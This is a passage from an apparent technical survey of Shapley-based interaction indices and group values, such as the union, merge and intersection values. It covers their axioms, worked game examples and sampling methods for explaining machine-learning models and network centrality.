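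The joint Shapley value can be positive for a pair whose members don't interact. For example, if three players each make one unit alone and gain nothing by cooperating, the joint Shapley value at order 2 is 5/9 for each player and 4/9 for each pair. The other three indices give each player 1 and each pair 0.

### What each index gives up

The differences between the first three indices are easiest to see for pairs at order 2. Let $g(x)$ again be the expected joint difference of a pair when each outsider turns up with probability $x$. Each index is an integral of this function with its own weights:

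| Index at order 2 | Weight on $g(x)$ | Game B: player, pair | Game C: player, pair | Four-player unanimity: player, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | $2(1-x)$ | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 |
| n-Shapley | $1$ | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | −1/4, 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | $6x(1-x)$ | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | −1/5, 3/10 |
| Joint Shapley | does not use $g(x)$ | 5/18, 1/18 | 1/9, 2/9 | 11/60, 2/45 |

The Shapley–Taylor index gives most weight to cases where few players outside the group are present, and Faith-Shap to cases where about half of them are. Faith-Shap is therefore a sensible choice for predicting what the model does when some of its inputs are missing. The Shapley–Taylor index is better if we want the value for each group smaller than $k$ to show only what that group does by itself, but everything else is then assigned to the groups of size $k$.

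When the order $k$ is greater than 1, none of the four indices generally gives single players their Shapley values, although the numbers can coincide in some games, such as C. The number for a player or a small group also depends on the order. In game C, player 1's numbers at orders 1, 2 and 3 are 1/3, 0 and 0 under the Shapley–Taylor index; 1/3, 1/3 and 0 under Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values; and 1/3, 1/9 and 2/21 under the joint Shapley value. Nothing about the player changes between orders, so an explanation that uses these indices should always state the order. The Grabisch–Roubens index doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on which other groups we report.

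### Estimating the indices

An exact calculation needs the worth of all $2^n$ coalitions, and with a machine-learning model, each worth takes at least one run of the model. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe *shapiq*, a software library that computes 18 indices and related quantities exactly for small games. For larger games, it has seven algorithms that approximate interaction indices and seven that approximate Shapley values. It also includes 11 benchmark games for comparing the algorithms.

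We can approximate an index by sampling coalitions. Each coalition's worth appears once in the Grabisch–Roubens formula for a group, with a known weight and sign. For an unbiased estimate, we draw coalitions at random, multiply each one's worth by its signed weight, divide by the probability of drawing it, and average the results. We can reuse the same draws for every group without new model runs.

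But the estimates get much noisier for larger groups. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) bounded the variance for the case where all coalition sizes are equally likely. For a fixed number of draws, the bound grows like $\log n$ for single players and like $n^{s-1}$ for groups of $s \geq 2$, so with 100 players it is about a hundred times larger for triples than for pairs.

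With Faith-Shap, we can instead run the regression on a sample of coalitions. But with 100 players and $k = 3$, the regression has 166,750 unknowns, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many model runs. Before 2025, methods that listed every possible interaction rarely went beyond about 20 inputs.

### Explaining large models

Kang and colleagues handled about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs, and each term switches sign depending on whether an even or odd number of the group's inputs are hidden. The term's coefficient is the group's Banzhaf interaction index, up to a factor that depends only on the group's size. Their method, SPEX, chooses which inputs to hide using an error-correcting code, so it can find the large coefficients without checking every group.

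SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. Accuracy was measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts when random inputs are hidden. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20 percent better than methods that score inputs one at a time. In one example with 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary to answer the question, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important three-way interaction.

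SPEX also helped explain a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model. The researchers changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which left no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among the words "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version.

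SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs, which takes a lot of computation with a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually do too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so they trained a set of them to imitate the language model and extracted the interactions from the trees.

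The ProxySPEX experiments used four datasets. Each input had 256 to 512 words in two of them, 64 to 128 sentences in the third, and 60 to 85 words and image patches in the fourth. The models included 8-billion-parameter Llama models and CLIP, which matches images with captions. On average, ProxySPEX had an $R^2$ about 15 to 25 percent higher than a linear model without interactions. Hiding the inputs that ProxySPEX picked also changed the output more than hiding those the linear model picked.

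These scores are weaker evidence about Shapley-type indices than they may seem. If we hide each of 500 words with probability 1/2, between 200 and 300 words almost always remain. An explanation can therefore have a high $R^2$ and still be wrong about coalitions with very few words or nearly all of them. The Grabisch–Roubens index gives each of those coalition sizes as much total weight as any other size.

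Thies and colleagues tested their method, ProxySHAP, against exact indices wherever they could compute them. ProxySHAP also trains trees to imitate the model, but computes the indices from the trees much faster. Each leaf of a tree applies when certain inputs are present and certain others are absent, which makes its dividends easy to write down. For example, a leaf that outputs 1 when input 1 is present and input 2 is absent is the game $u_1 - u_{12}$, so the pair's index is −1. Adding up the leaves' indices gives the exact index for the trees, and sampling the differences between the trees and the model can then correct for the trees' errors.

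Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude. It could also estimate pair interactions among more than 1,000 inputs. Many of the tested models were themselves made of decision trees, which may favor the method, but it also had lower errors on language, image and graph models.

Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. When they explained how CLIP matched 200 images with their captions, with about 60 to 72 players each, the correction made the calculation about ten times as slow without improving the explanations.

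### Merging the inputs instead

If we already know which inputs belong together, we can avoid most of this work by treating each group as one player. *An Anatomically Guided and Optimization-Refined Radiomics Framework for Opportunistic Osteoporosis Assessment* does this with groups of image measurements, which a program uses to assess osteoporosis from MRI scans of the lower spine. To find a coalition's worth, the researchers keep the patient's own measurements for the groups in it, replace the rest with those of other patients, and average the program's output. They then compute each group's Shapley value and average its absolute value over all patients.

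This approach puts all the inputs into groups, whereas the merge value leaves the outsiders separate. The credit is therefore divided only among groups. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, which relates brain scans to age and cognition, describes the same approach as a way to handle thousands of measurements by combining them into at most 30 groups. The software package *shapr* (2025) can do the calculation if given a list of groups.

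For each patient, the groups' values add up to the total, as Shapley values always do. This additivity is generally lost when the absolute values are averaged across patients, because positive and negative values no longer cancel.

Merging also produces no interaction terms within or between groups. To see how the groups affect one another, we can compute an interaction index with the groups as players. With 30 groups, there are only 435 pairs to estimate.

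## Removing the members one at a time

In game A, which has two separate pairs, losing players 1 and 3 does more damage than losing players 1 and 2, but the sum value and the merge value are 1 for both groups. Kępczyński and Skibski break this tie with sequential elimination. They record the Shapley value of one member, remove her from the game, record the next member's Shapley value in the remaining game, and continue until they have removed the whole group. The group's value is the total of these Shapley values.

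Removing a player deletes every coalition she belongs to and leaves the worths and dividends of the other coalitions unchanged. In game A, player 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. Without her, player 2 has no partner and a value of 0, so the group $\{1,2\}$ gets $1/2 + 0 = 1/2$. Player 3 still has player 4 as a partner and a value of 1/2, so $\{1,3\}$ gets $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$.

### Why the order doesn't matter

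The method would be of little use if the total depended on who left first. In the discussion of mergers, the firm can produce one unit with either of two workers. Its Shapley value is 2/3, and each worker's is 1/6. If we remove the firm and then worker 1, we record 2/3 and then 0. If we remove worker 1 first, we record 1/6, and then 1/2 for the firm, which now needs worker 2. The total is 2/3 either way.

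Write $\phi_i(N)$ for player $i$'s value in the full game and $\phi_i(N \setminus j)$ for her value after $j$ has left. The two totals are equal when $\phi_i(N) + \phi_j(N \setminus i) = \phi_j(N) + \phi_i(N \setminus j)$, or equivalently

$$\phi_i(N) - \phi_i(N \setminus j) = \phi_j(N) - \phi_j(N \setminus i).$$

This is Myerson's property of balanced contributions, which we used to show that two merging players share their gain equally. The Shapley value has it because the two players get equal shares of $m(T)$ in every coalition $T$ they both belong to, so each side is the sum of $m(T)/t$ over those coalitions.

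For a larger group, swapping two consecutive members in the order of removal doesn't change the values we record for the others. By balanced contributions, it doesn't change the total for these two either. We can turn any order into any other by such swaps, so the total never depends on the order. Conversely, if the order never matters for pairs, the value must have balanced contributions.

Kępczyński and Skibski prove that sequential elimination also works for every other semivalue whose weights are consistent across different numbers of players. It fails for the hybrid that uses the Shapley value when $n$ is odd and the Banzhaf value when $n$ is even. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are all necessary and player 4 is null. The group $\{1,4\}$ gets 1/4 if player 1 leaves first, but 1/3 if player 4 does.

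*The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) describes the same property in terms of buying players out of a game one at a time. Each player is paid her value in the game among those still present, and the total paid must not depend on the order. The paper mentions the nucleolus as a well-known rule that fails this test. The nucleolus divides $v(N)$ so that the largest complaint of any coalition is as small as possible. In the example of the firm, it gives the firm the whole unit, because the workers can undercut each other. Buying out the firm and then worker 1 therefore costs 1 in total. In the reverse order, worker 1 costs nothing and the firm then costs 1/2, for a total of 1/2.

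### The potential

For the Shapley value, we can find the total without going through the removals. The idea comes from a different problem, which is that the players' contributions to the full player set, $v(N) - v(N \setminus i)$, don't usually add up to $v(N)$. They add up to 3 in game B, the three-player unanimity game, and to 0 in game C, three-player majority. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, explains that we can get around this by summarizing each game with another number, chosen so that the players' contributions to that number add up to $v(N)$.

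Call the number $P(N)$, with $P(\varnothing) = 0$. The condition is

$$\sum_{i \in N} \big[P(N) - P(N \setminus i)\big] = v(N).$$

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, proved that only one function satisfies this in every game. They called it the potential, and showed that each player's contribution to it is her Shapley value. Uniqueness follows from solving the condition for $P(N)$:

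$$P(N) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[v(N) + \sum_{i \in N} P(N \setminus i)\Big].$$

This determines the potential of every game from the potentials of smaller games. In game C, a single player has potential 0, a pair has $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0 + 0) = 1/2$, and all three players have $\tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 3/2) = 5/6$.

In terms of dividends, the potential is

$$P(N) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} \frac{m(T)}{t}.$$

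When player $i$ leaves, the terms for her coalitions, which add up to $\phi_i(v)$, disappear. In game C, the formula gives $3/2 - 2/3 = 5/6$ again.

Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities*, explain another method, which Casajus found in 2014, for computing the potential. The players enter a restaurant one by one. Each newcomer either takes an empty table or joins one of the players already there, with all choices equally likely. The potential is the expected total worth of the tables once everyone has sat down. In game C, the total is 1 unless all three players sit alone, which happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 1/6$, so the potential is 5/6.

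### The union value

If we remove the members of $S$ one at a time, each Shapley value we record is a drop in the potential. Adding the drops gives the union value:

$$U_S(v) = P(N) - P(N \setminus S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} \frac{m(T)}{t}.$$

The union value includes one share of the dividend of every coalition that loses a member, however many it loses, while the sum value includes a share for each lost member. *Union Shapley Value* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) originally presented the union value as the effect of removing the whole group from the game. The revised version of June 2026 builds the value up by removing members one at a time.

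There is also a formula in terms of worths:

$$U_S(v) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} \frac{(t-1)!\,(n-t)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T) - v(T \setminus S)\big].$$

Each bracket is the amount a coalition $T$ loses when the members of $S$ leave it. Unlike the merge value, the union value includes coalitions that contain only part of the group.

### Two characterizations

Kępczyński and Skibski characterize the union value in two ways. Both use efficiency for single players and one further axiom.

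The first option is to require a potential for groups, meaning a function $f$ such that the value of every group $S$ is $f(N) - f(N \setminus S)$. For groups of one, this requirement and efficiency are the conditions Hart and Mas-Colell used, so $f$ must be $P$.

The other option is to extend balanced contributions to any two groups $S$ and $T$. Writing $\varphi_S(N)$ for the value of group $S$, and 0 for the value of an empty group, the axiom requires

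$$\varphi_S(N) - \varphi_{S \setminus T}(N \setminus T) = \varphi_T(N) - \varphi_{T \setminus S}(N \setminus S).$$

If the groups have no members in common, each must lose as much when the other leaves. The sum value fails this in game B, where $\{1,2\}$ loses 2/3 when player 3 leaves, but player 3 loses only 1/3 when $\{1,2\}$ leaves. The merge value fails too, with losses of 1/2 and 1/3. If $T$ is a single member $i$ of $S$, the axiom becomes

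$$\varphi_S(N) = \varphi_i(N) + \varphi_{S \setminus i}(N \setminus i),$$

which is one step of sequential elimination.

Neither characterization needs linearity, symmetry or the null player axiom. But both come close to assuming their conclusion, much as the recursive axiom does for the Grabisch–Roubens index. Someone who doubts that a group's value should be what the game loses when the group leaves has little reason to accept either axiom. Balanced contributions is more persuasive for groups with no common members, but that part of the axiom is not enough to determine the values, because we could add any number that depends only on worths inside the group to the value of every larger group without changing either side of the equation.

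Sequential elimination also works for some values that are not semivalues. In voting games, the Holler–Packel value counts the minimal winning coalitions a player belongs to. A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose whenever any one member left. Haradau and Napel show that the potential of this value is the total number of minimal winning coalitions. Their example with seven players has five minimal winning coalitions, and players 3 and 4 belong to four each. Removing player 3 leaves one coalition, which includes player 4, so sequential elimination gives the pair $4 + 1 = 5$. Adding the two players' separate counts gives 8, because the three coalitions that contain both players are counted twice.

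### What the members share

When player $j$ leaves, player $i$ loses her shares of the dividends of the coalitions that contain both. For a pair, this loss is the intersection value. Kępczyński and Skibski define it for any group as

$$X_S(v) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{t}.$$

For two players, the union and intersection values add up to the sum value:

$$U_{ij}(v) + X_{ij}(v) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_j(v).$$

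A coalition contributes one share of its dividend to the union value if it contains at least one of the two players, and one share to the intersection value if it contains both. These two values therefore add up to the sum value. The merge value and the Grabisch–Roubens index do not. For $\{1,2\}$ in game A, both are 1, but the sum value is also 1.

| Group | Sum value | Merge value | Union value | Intersection value |
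|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ in A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\{1,3\}$ in A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{1,2\}$ in B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $\{1,2\}$ in C | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| $\{1,2\}$ in D | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

The names suggest two overlapping sets, which is an accurate picture in positive games but not when dividends are negative. The two lamps in game D overlap completely in the everyday sense, yet their intersection value is −1/2, because each lamp is worth more once the other is removed. The players share a joint surplus, which is negative here.

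For larger groups, we get the union value by inclusion–exclusion, as when counting the elements of overlapping sets. Add the values of the single members, subtract the intersection values of the pairs, add those of the triples, and so on:

$$U_S(v) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} (-1)^{r-1} X_R(v).$$

A coalition that contains $q$ members of $S$ appears $q$ times among the single members, $\binom{q}{2}$ times among the pairs and so on, and the alternating total is always 1. For all three players in game C, the formula gives $3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} - 3\big({-\tfrac{1}{6}}\big) + \big({-\tfrac{2}{3}}\big) = \tfrac{5}{6}$, which is the potential. Multiplying the intersection value by the size of the group gives the weights $s/t$, as in the chaining interaction index.

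### An example with three players

Kępczyński and Skibski illustrate both values with the game

$$v = u_1 + 3u_2 + 4u_3 + 6u_{12} + 16u_{13}.$$

Alone, player 1 makes 1 unit, player 2 makes 3 and player 3 makes 4. Players 1 and 2 make an extra 6 units when they work together, and players 1 and 3 make an extra 16. The Shapley values are $1 + 3 + 8 = 12$ for player 1, $3 + 3 = 6$ for player 2 and $4 + 8 = 12$ for player 3.

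| Group | Sum value | Union value | Intersection value | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ | 18 | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| $\{1,3\}$ | 24 | 16 | 8 | 21 |
| $\{2,3\}$ | 18 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| $\{1,2,3\}$ | 30 | 19 | 0 | 30 |

The pair $\{1,3\}$ has the highest sum and merge values, which are equal for every pair in this game. But much of the value of players 1 and 3 comes from working together. After player 1 leaves, player 3 is worth only 4, so their union value is $12 + 4 = 16$. Players 2 and 3 don't interact, and their union value is $6 + 12 = 18$. The union value therefore ranks $\{2,3\}$ above $\{1,3\}$, which matches the loss of output. Without players 2 and 3, 1 of the 30 units remains, compared with 3 units without players 1 and 3.

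### Choosing whom to remove

If we add player $i$ to a group $S$, its union value rises by her Shapley value in the game without $S$:

$$U_{S \cup i}(v) - U_S(v) = \phi_i(N \setminus S).$$

Flores and colleagues split the increase in the merge value into two terms, and this is the first. The second, the average complementarity between the player and the group, does not appear here. The union value therefore does not count what a group's members could achieve together, apart from their effect on the rest of the game.

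The merge value and the union value rank two pairs in opposite order in the double-star network, where a hub links two centers with three leaves each. The merge value is 0.67 for a center and the hub and 0.50 for the two centers, while the union value is 0.40 for a center and the hub and 0.51 for the two centers. A center and the hub form a connected piece by themselves, but removing them leaves the other center linked to its three leaves. Removing both centers leaves no links.

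In a positive game, the group with the highest union value is the one whose removal reduces the potential the most. Kępczyński and Skibski connect this to the core, the set of ways to divide $v(N)$ that give every coalition at least its worth. Suppose that some division in the core splits $v(N)$ among only $k$ players. The other players get nothing, so no coalition of them is worth anything. Removing the $k$ players therefore reduces the potential to zero, and no group can have a higher union value.

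For example, let $v = u_{12} + u_{345}$ and choose two players. The group $\{1,3\}$ has the highest union value, $1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6$, and the allocation that pays players 1 and 3 one unit each is in the core. The sum value and the merge value are both highest for $\{1,2\}$, at 1. But no allocation that pays only players 1 and 2 is in the core, because players 3, 4 and 5 can make one unit by themselves.

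Researchers who study attacks on networks or select variables for statistical models have long used a related shortcut, picking the best remaining element at each step. The order of removal doesn't affect the total for a given group, but it can affect which group this shortcut finds. In the three-player example, players 1 and 3 tie for first place. If we start with player 3, the best addition is player 2, for a total of 18, but if we start with player 1, the best addition is player 3, for a total of only 16. In a positive game, the shortcut always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the highest union value for a group of that size. This is a standard guarantee for problems in which each item counts only once, no matter how many times it is covered.

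### Three objections

The union value looks odd if we read it as a group's earnings. In game A, the pair $\{1,2\}$ makes 1 on its own but gets only 1/2. The full player set gets 1 instead of $v(N) = 2$ in game A, and 19 instead of 30 in the three-player example. The two substitutes in game D get 3/2, although together they are worth 1.

The natural reply is that the union value measures the damage done by removing the members and does not divide anything among them. This explains the result in game D. Removing the first lamp leaves the room without a spare, and the potential falls by 1/2. Removing the second leaves the room dark, and the potential falls by 1. In the formula based on worths, the coalitions $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ each lose 1 and have weight 1/2, so the total is 3/2. For groups of two or more, these weights generally add up to more than 1, so the union value is not an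 average loss.

The reply works less well for the other two objections. Removing $\{1,2\}$ from game A destroys a whole unit of output, and removing everyone destroys all of it. If we know all the outsiders will be present, the external value, $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$, measures the lost output. The union value includes the same dividends but divides each by the size of its coalition, which can change the ranking. In the game $u_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}u_{2345}$, removing player 2 destroys more output than removing player 1, but player 2 has a union value of only 3/8, while player 1 has a union value of 1.

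That difference comes from the Shapley value, which the union value must equal for single players. It makes sense if we don't know who else will take part, since a coalition of four is less likely to be complete than a coalition of one. The union value is therefore most useful for comparing groups whose removal would do damage under uncertain conditions, but it doesn't measure how many units we would lose.

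Sequential elimination also assumes that a departure leaves the worths of the remaining coalitions unchanged. This may be false if a coalition's worth depends on how outsiders organize, as when the profits of one group of firms depend on whether its rivals merge. We then need a rule for what each coalition is worth after a departure, and under some rules the order of removal matters. Dutta and colleagues showed in 2010 that every rule for which the order doesn't matter leads to exactly one potential, and Casajus and colleagues build on this result.

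### Groups of nodes in a network

Kucharczuk and Skibski apply the same idea to vitality indices, which score a node by what a network loses without it. Let $f(G)$ be a number that summarizes the network $G$. The score of node $i$ is $f(G) - f(G - i)$, where $G - i$ is the network without $i$ and its links. If $f$ counts links, the score is the node's degree.

Each vitality index has exactly one extension of the form $f(G) - f(G - S)$ to groups. If there were two, there would be a smallest network in which they differ. Remove one member of a group on which they differ in that network. The two extensions agree on that member's score, and they agree on the rest of the group because the remaining network is smaller, so they must agree on the whole group, a contradiction. The extension is always the union value of a game in which a set of nodes is worth the total of its members' scores in the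 network containing only those nodes. The theorem covers only measures defined by removal, so it doesn't rule out other ways of scoring groups, such as adding up their members' scores.

For degree, the extension counts the links that touch the group, each of them once. Kucharczuk and Skibski compare degree with attachment centrality, which is the Shapley value of the game in which $t$ nodes forming $K$ connected pieces are worth $2(t-K)$. Both indices give isolated nodes zero and give all nodes with a single link the same score. They differ in the total score of a connected piece, which depends only on the number of links for degree and only on the number of nodes for attachment centrality. Apart from a constant factor, each is the only vitality index with its combination of properties.

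One of their examples is a ring of four nodes, each with a tail of two more nodes. Each ring node has an attachment centrality of 2.5, so any two have a sum value of 5. Removing two opposite ring nodes breaks the network into four pieces and scores $2.5 + 3 = 5.5$. Removing two neighbors leaves one long path and two short ones, and scores $2.5 + 2 = 4.5$.

Kucharczuk and Skibski also return to the network of the September 11 hijackers, which Flores and colleagues studied with a different game. Hamza Alghamdi has the highest attachment centrality, 3.32, followed by Hani Hanjour with 3.00. Marwan Al-Shehhi is fourth with 2.59. But the highest-scoring pair is Alghamdi and Al-Shehhi, with 6.33, which is more than the sum of their individual scores, 5.91. Two other men are connected to the rest of the network only through these two, so removing both cuts them off. Under group degree, the highest-scoring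 pair is Nawaf Alhazmi and Al-Shehhi, who have seven and six links and aren't linked to each other.

Merging the nodes of a network can produce much stranger results. In another example, two unimportant nodes at the edge of a network get a high score as a group because merging them puts the new node in the middle of a long path. This is not an objection to the merge value itself, since merging players in a coalitional game creates no new links.

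To value a group of $s$ nodes, we compute one node's score, remove that node, and repeat, so the work is at most $s$ times that for a single node in the full network. But Kucharczuk and Skibski prove that finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every network unless P = NP. They assume only that $f$ doesn't depend on the nodes' names and that a network with links has a higher $f$ than the same nodes without links.

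The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some set of $k$ nodes touches every link. If such a set exists, removing it leaves no links, so it scores higher than any set of $k$ nodes that misses a link. A method that always found the best group would therefore solve the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

For attachment centrality, even a single node's score is hard to compute exactly, so Kucharczuk and Skibski estimate the union value by sampling. They put all the players in a random order. Each time a member of $S$ arrives, they take the set $T$ of players now present, including her, and compute

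$$\frac{v(T) - v(T \setminus S)}{|T \cap S|}.$$

They add these numbers for each order and average the sums over many orders. The division is needed because any member of $S$ in $T$ can be the last player in $T$ to arrive, so $T$ would otherwise count once for each such member.

We can check this for $\{1,2\}$ in game C. If player 3 arrives second or third, the first member to arrive contributes 0 and the second contributes 1/2. If player 3 arrives first, the next player completes a majority and contributes 1, and the last contributes 1/2. Player 3's three positions are equally likely, so the members' average total contribution is $\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2}\big) = \tfrac{5}{6}$, as before.

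The estimate is unbiased, but Kucharczuk and Skibski give no error bounds or running times, so it is unclear how many orders a large network would need. At least for attachment centrality, each step takes little computation, because it only requires counting the connected pieces with and without the group.

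## Which properties a group value should satisfy

The sum, merge, union and intersection values and the Grabisch–Roubens index all give a group of one its member's Shapley value. For larger groups they differ, and some axioms support each one. Several of those axioms conflict, so choosing a value means deciding which properties to give up.

### Giving up the Shapley value for single players

Some measures of groups do not extend the Shapley value, because they differ from it when the group is a single player. For example, the worth $v(S)$ gives a single player $v(i)$. In game C (three-player majority), this is 0 for every player, but each player's Shapley value is 1/3.

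Kępczyński and Skibski mention another exception, which AlShebli and co-authors published in 2019. Three of those co-authors, Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, had already described a measure of this kind in *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (2014). They imagine a teacher who gives two groups of three students the same grade, 70. One group consists of shy students who usually contribute little, but who are friends and do well together. The other consists of good leaders who do well in most groups but argue with each other. The teacher expected less than 70 from the shy students and more than 70 from the leaders.

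To work out what to expect of a player, Rahwan and colleagues average her Shapley value over all the games we can make by removing other players. If $\phi_i(T)$ is her Shapley value when only the members of $T$ take part, the synergy of a group is

$$\chi_S(v) = v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \bar\phi_i(v), \qquad \bar\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{T \ni i} \phi_i(T).$$

In game C, player 1's Shapley value is 0 when she is alone, 1/2 with either of the others and 1/3 with both, so her average is also 1/3. The synergy is then $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$ for a pair, 0 for all three players and −1/3 for a single player.

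Rahwan and colleagues define synergy as a departure from the norm, and working alone is only one of the situations that make up the norm, so even a single person can have a negative synergy. They don't use solo performance as the standard because a bright but socially anxious student may excel alone and do worse in every group. If we compared each group's grade with its members' solo grades, we would blame all of that student's groups for a drop that has little to do with the other members.

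Rahwan and colleagues prove that only their synergy measure satisfies five axioms, two of which largely determine it. The first requires that subtracting each group's synergy from its worth leaves an additive game, so a group's normal worth is the sum of fixed amounts, one for each member. The second requires that synergy average zero across all groups.

The measure doesn't give a group's worth. In game A, which has two separate pairs, it assigns 1/2 to $\{1,2\}$ and −1/2 to $\{1,3\}$. Players 1 and 3 do make a bad team, but the other players can't produce anything when both are absent.

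### Group values as tables of weights

Kępczyński and Skibski show how far a few ordinary axioms determine a group value. They extend linearity and symmetry from players to groups and add three more:

- **Dummy player:** a dummy player gets her own worth, and adding her to a group raises its value by that amount.
- **Weak monotonicity:** no group has a negative value in a positive game, where all dividends are non-negative.
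- **Null player out:** removing a null player from the game leaves the values of the groups without her unchanged.

A group value satisfies these five axioms exactly when it has the form

$$\varphi_S(v) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} w(q,t)\, m(T), \qquad q = |T \cap S|,$$

with non-negative weights and $w(1,1) = 1$. Kępczyński and Skibski call such rules group semivalues. The weight of a dividend depends only on the size of the coalition and on how many of its members belong to the group.

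To see why, consider the game $u_T$, in which the group's value is the weight of $m(T)$ by linearity. Any member of $S$ outside $T$ is a null player, so the dummy player axiom lets us drop her from the group. The remaining players outside $T$ are also null, and we can remove them from the game. This leaves $q$ members of the group in a game where all $t$ players are indispensable, so by symmetry the group's value depends only on $q$ and $t$. If $q = 0$, the group contains only null players and its value is zero.

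So $w(q,t)$ is the value of a group of $q$ players in a game where nobody can produce anything without all $t$. Here are the weights for a coalition of four:

| Group value | $w(q,t)$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=3$ | $q=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $q/t$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Merge | $1/(t-q+1)$ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Union | $1/t$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Worth, $v(S)$ | 1 if $q=t$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
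| External, $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chaining value has no row because its weights also depend on the size of the group. The weights in Rahwan and colleagues' synergy measure depend only on $q$ and $t$, but some are negative, and $w(1,1)$ is 0 because a dummy player has no synergy.

The column for $q = 1$ shows how a rule values single players. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that the entries in this column are $1/t$ if and only if the single players' values add up to $v(N)$, so a group semivalue is efficient for single players exactly when it agrees with the Shapley value.

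We can also start from a different player value. Suppose a single player gets the fraction $p_t$ of the dividend of a coalition of $t$ players. For a group of $q$ players, adding up the members' values gives the weight $q\,p_t$, merging them gives $p_{t-q+1}$, and removing them one at a time gives $p_t$. For the Banzhaf value, $p_t = 1/2^{t-1}$, so a pair in game B, the three-player unanimity game, gets 1/2 by addition, 1/2 by merging and 1/4 by sequential elimination. Choosing a player value is thus a separate decision from choosing how to extend it to groups.

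### When all players are indispensable

Once we accept the five axioms and the Shapley value for single players, all that remains is to decide what a group of $s$ players should get in the game $u_N$, where all $n$ players are indispensable. The three group values correspond to three answers:

- **Group proportionality:** a group's value is proportional to its size, so it gets $s/n$. The result is the sum value.
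- **The rule of Flores and colleagues:** the group counts as one player among $n-s+1$ and gets $1/(n-s+1)$. The result is the merge value.
- **Group equality:** all groups get the same. Since a single player gets $1/n$, so does every group, and the result is the union value.

For nine players out of ten, the answers are 9/10, 1/2 and 1/10.

As we saw, the choice between $1/(n-s+1)$ and $s/n$ is all that separates the axioms of Flores and colleagues for the merge value from a set of axioms for the sum. Every group semivalue satisfies their other three axioms: linearity, the null player axiom and coalitional balanced contributions. For coalitional balanced contributions, this is because the effect of player $j$ on what $i$ adds to the group equals

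$$\sum_{T \ni i,j} \big[w(q+1,t) - w(q,t)\big]\, m(T), \qquad q = |T \cap S|,$$

with $w(0,t) = 0$, and the formula stays the same if we exchange $i$ and $j$.

With $1/n$ as the answer, the same axioms give the union value, by the same proof. The union value, like the merge value, accounts for how the members depend on one another, so Flores and colleagues go too far in concluding that anyone who wants to extend the Shapley value and account for synergy within the group must use the merge value.

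$s/n$ makes sense as a group's pay but is hard to defend as a measure of its power. If nine people can each veto a bill, a single veto blocks it, so the nine together have no more power to block it than any one of them has alone.

Flores and colleagues cite Alvin Roth's 1977 work on the Shapley value as a utility function to support the value $1/(n-s+1)$. Roth calls a player neutral to strategic risk if she values being one of $k$ indispensable players the same as receiving $1/k$ for certain. If a group acts as one of $n-s+1$ indispensable players and is neutral in the same way, its position is worth $1/(n-s+1)$.

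Their other argument, that all parties have the same power in a unanimous vote, is true of the players in any one merged game. If nine of ten voters form a party, the party and the remaining voter each have a Shapley value of 1/2. But the merge value of the remaining voter, taken as a group of one, is 1/10, because we calculate it in a game where the nine have not merged. So the larger party is more powerful if we use the merge value to compare groups of different sizes. If we read the argument as a claim about groups, it supports group equality.

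Kępczyński and Skibski defend group equality by arguing that no value is created if any player or group refuses to cooperate. That explains why all groups should get the same amount, but not why the amount should be $1/n$. The external value also treats all groups equally in this game, but it gives each group 1, which is what everyone would lose if that group refused. The figure $1/n$ comes from the Shapley value of a single player, which allows for uncertainty about the outsiders, but there are no outsiders when the group is all of $N$.

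Other answers are also possible. An average of two group semivalues is again a group semivalue, so we could average the sum and the union value and give a group $(s+1)/(2n)$. The five axioms allow this number, although it is difficult to think of a use for it.

### Worth and synergy

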